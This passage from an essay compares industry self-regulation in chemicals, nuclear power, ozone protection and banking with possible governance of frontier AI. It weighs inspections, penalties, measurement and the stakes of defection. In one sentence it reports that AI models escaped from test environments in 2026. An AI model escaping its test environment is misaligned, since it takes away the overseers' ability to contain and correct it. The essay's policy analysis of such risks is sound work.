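| Who checked | Each company itself, then outside certifiers from 2005 | INPO and engineers from other utilities, with a federal regulator behind them | Governments, with scientists sampling the air | National bank supervisors |
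| What a breach cost | Expulsion in theory | Pressure from other executives, dearer insurance and possibly a shutdown | Possible loss of treaty privileges, including trade | Action by the national supervisor, and investors' distrust |
| Who stayed outside | Most chemical companies | No nuclear utility, though some reactor start-ups are hesitating | At first China and India, later almost nobody | Lenders that weren't banks |
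| Measured result | Members improved no faster than others | Far fewer shutdowns and accidents, with no comparison group | CFC output down by over 80% in a decade | Higher capital ratios, which gradually came to mean less |

A utility without INPO's approval risked losing its insurance, and a country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. But a chemical company lost little by ignoring Responsible Care, and even less by joining and doing nothing. King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in being lenient.

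The oil spill commission similarly concluded that government must stay strongly involved even where an industry polices itself well. One of its examples was a voluntary program, started by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, the agency's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

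The Basel accord shows that a penalty isn't enough. Government supervisors backed it, and about 100 countries eventually adopted it. Banks mostly kept the rule as written but found ways to take more risk within it, because its five categories measured risk so crudely. A ton of CFCs is much harder to reclassify. INPO suggests that safety rules can work out of public view, and the later history of Responsible Care suggests that an outside audit isn't sufficient.

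Profit also helped in both of the more successful cases. DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes, and a reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. Maxwell and Briscoe called alliances between environmentalists and self-interested companies coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Rules may last where companies would have found them tolerable anyway, and inspections and penalties may get more credit than they deserve. Four cases can't settle this, particularly as the case with the most careful comparison between members and non-members is also the one where the rules seem to have worked worst.

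### How far the comparison reaches AI

People have tried to copy these successes before. The oil spill commission thought that the oil industry could learn from INPO, because in both industries a disaster at one company hurts all of them and companies need the government's permission to operate. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that America's reactors stood on only 66 sites and belonged to only 26 utilities, a difference from the oil industry that would complicate copying INPO. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the Montreal Protocol could be a model for climate policy, because the cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many users, whereas the cost of preventing climate change would fall heavily on particular industries.

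Frontier AI has few companies, which is the strongest reason to compare it with nuclear power or CFCs. A handful of labs can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could. But only the frontier has so few companies, and open-weight developers, like the new reactor companies, may not feel bound by an arrangement the incumbents designed.

The labs' reputations are also less closely tied together than those of nuclear operators. The Three Mile Island accident kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than 30 years, so every utility had reason to fear mistakes at other utilities. AI models escaped from test environments in 2026, but Anthropic still had a record share listing that November. A much worse accident could change this, but labs would then write their rules after the disaster, as the chemical and nuclear industries did.

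A regulator can count tons of CFCs or emergency shutdowns, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Training compute is easy to count, but like Basel's risk categories, it is only a rough measure of danger. A lab can train a model just below a compute threshold to avoid a rule, much as a bank can lend for 11 months instead of 13 to keep a loan in a lower-risk category.

AI also changes much faster than these industries. Banks had more than four years to reach the 8% ratio, and their workarounds took about a decade to become a serious problem. INPO has had more than 40 years to improve its inspections. The Montreal Protocol is the more useful precedent here because it included a procedure for tightening its limits over time, which governments used within three years of signing, though even three years is a long time in AI.

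Trade restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that countries refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from any place that an international body had not certified. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell which AI model helped design it. In 1993 the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that they couldn't feasibly ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

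The largest difference between AI and older industries may be how much a company could gain by breaking the rules. A utility that skipped an inspection could save some money, but it couldn't take over the world's electricity supply. Higher insurance premiums would hardly matter to a lab that expects the next model to decide the race. If no lead turns out to be decisive, the older cases become a better guide for AI.

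DuPont could also replace CFCs with another product that cooled refrigerators just as well. A lab that already has strong safeguards is in a similar position when a law requires them. But if a law limited how capable models could become, or how quickly, no lab would have a substitute to sell.
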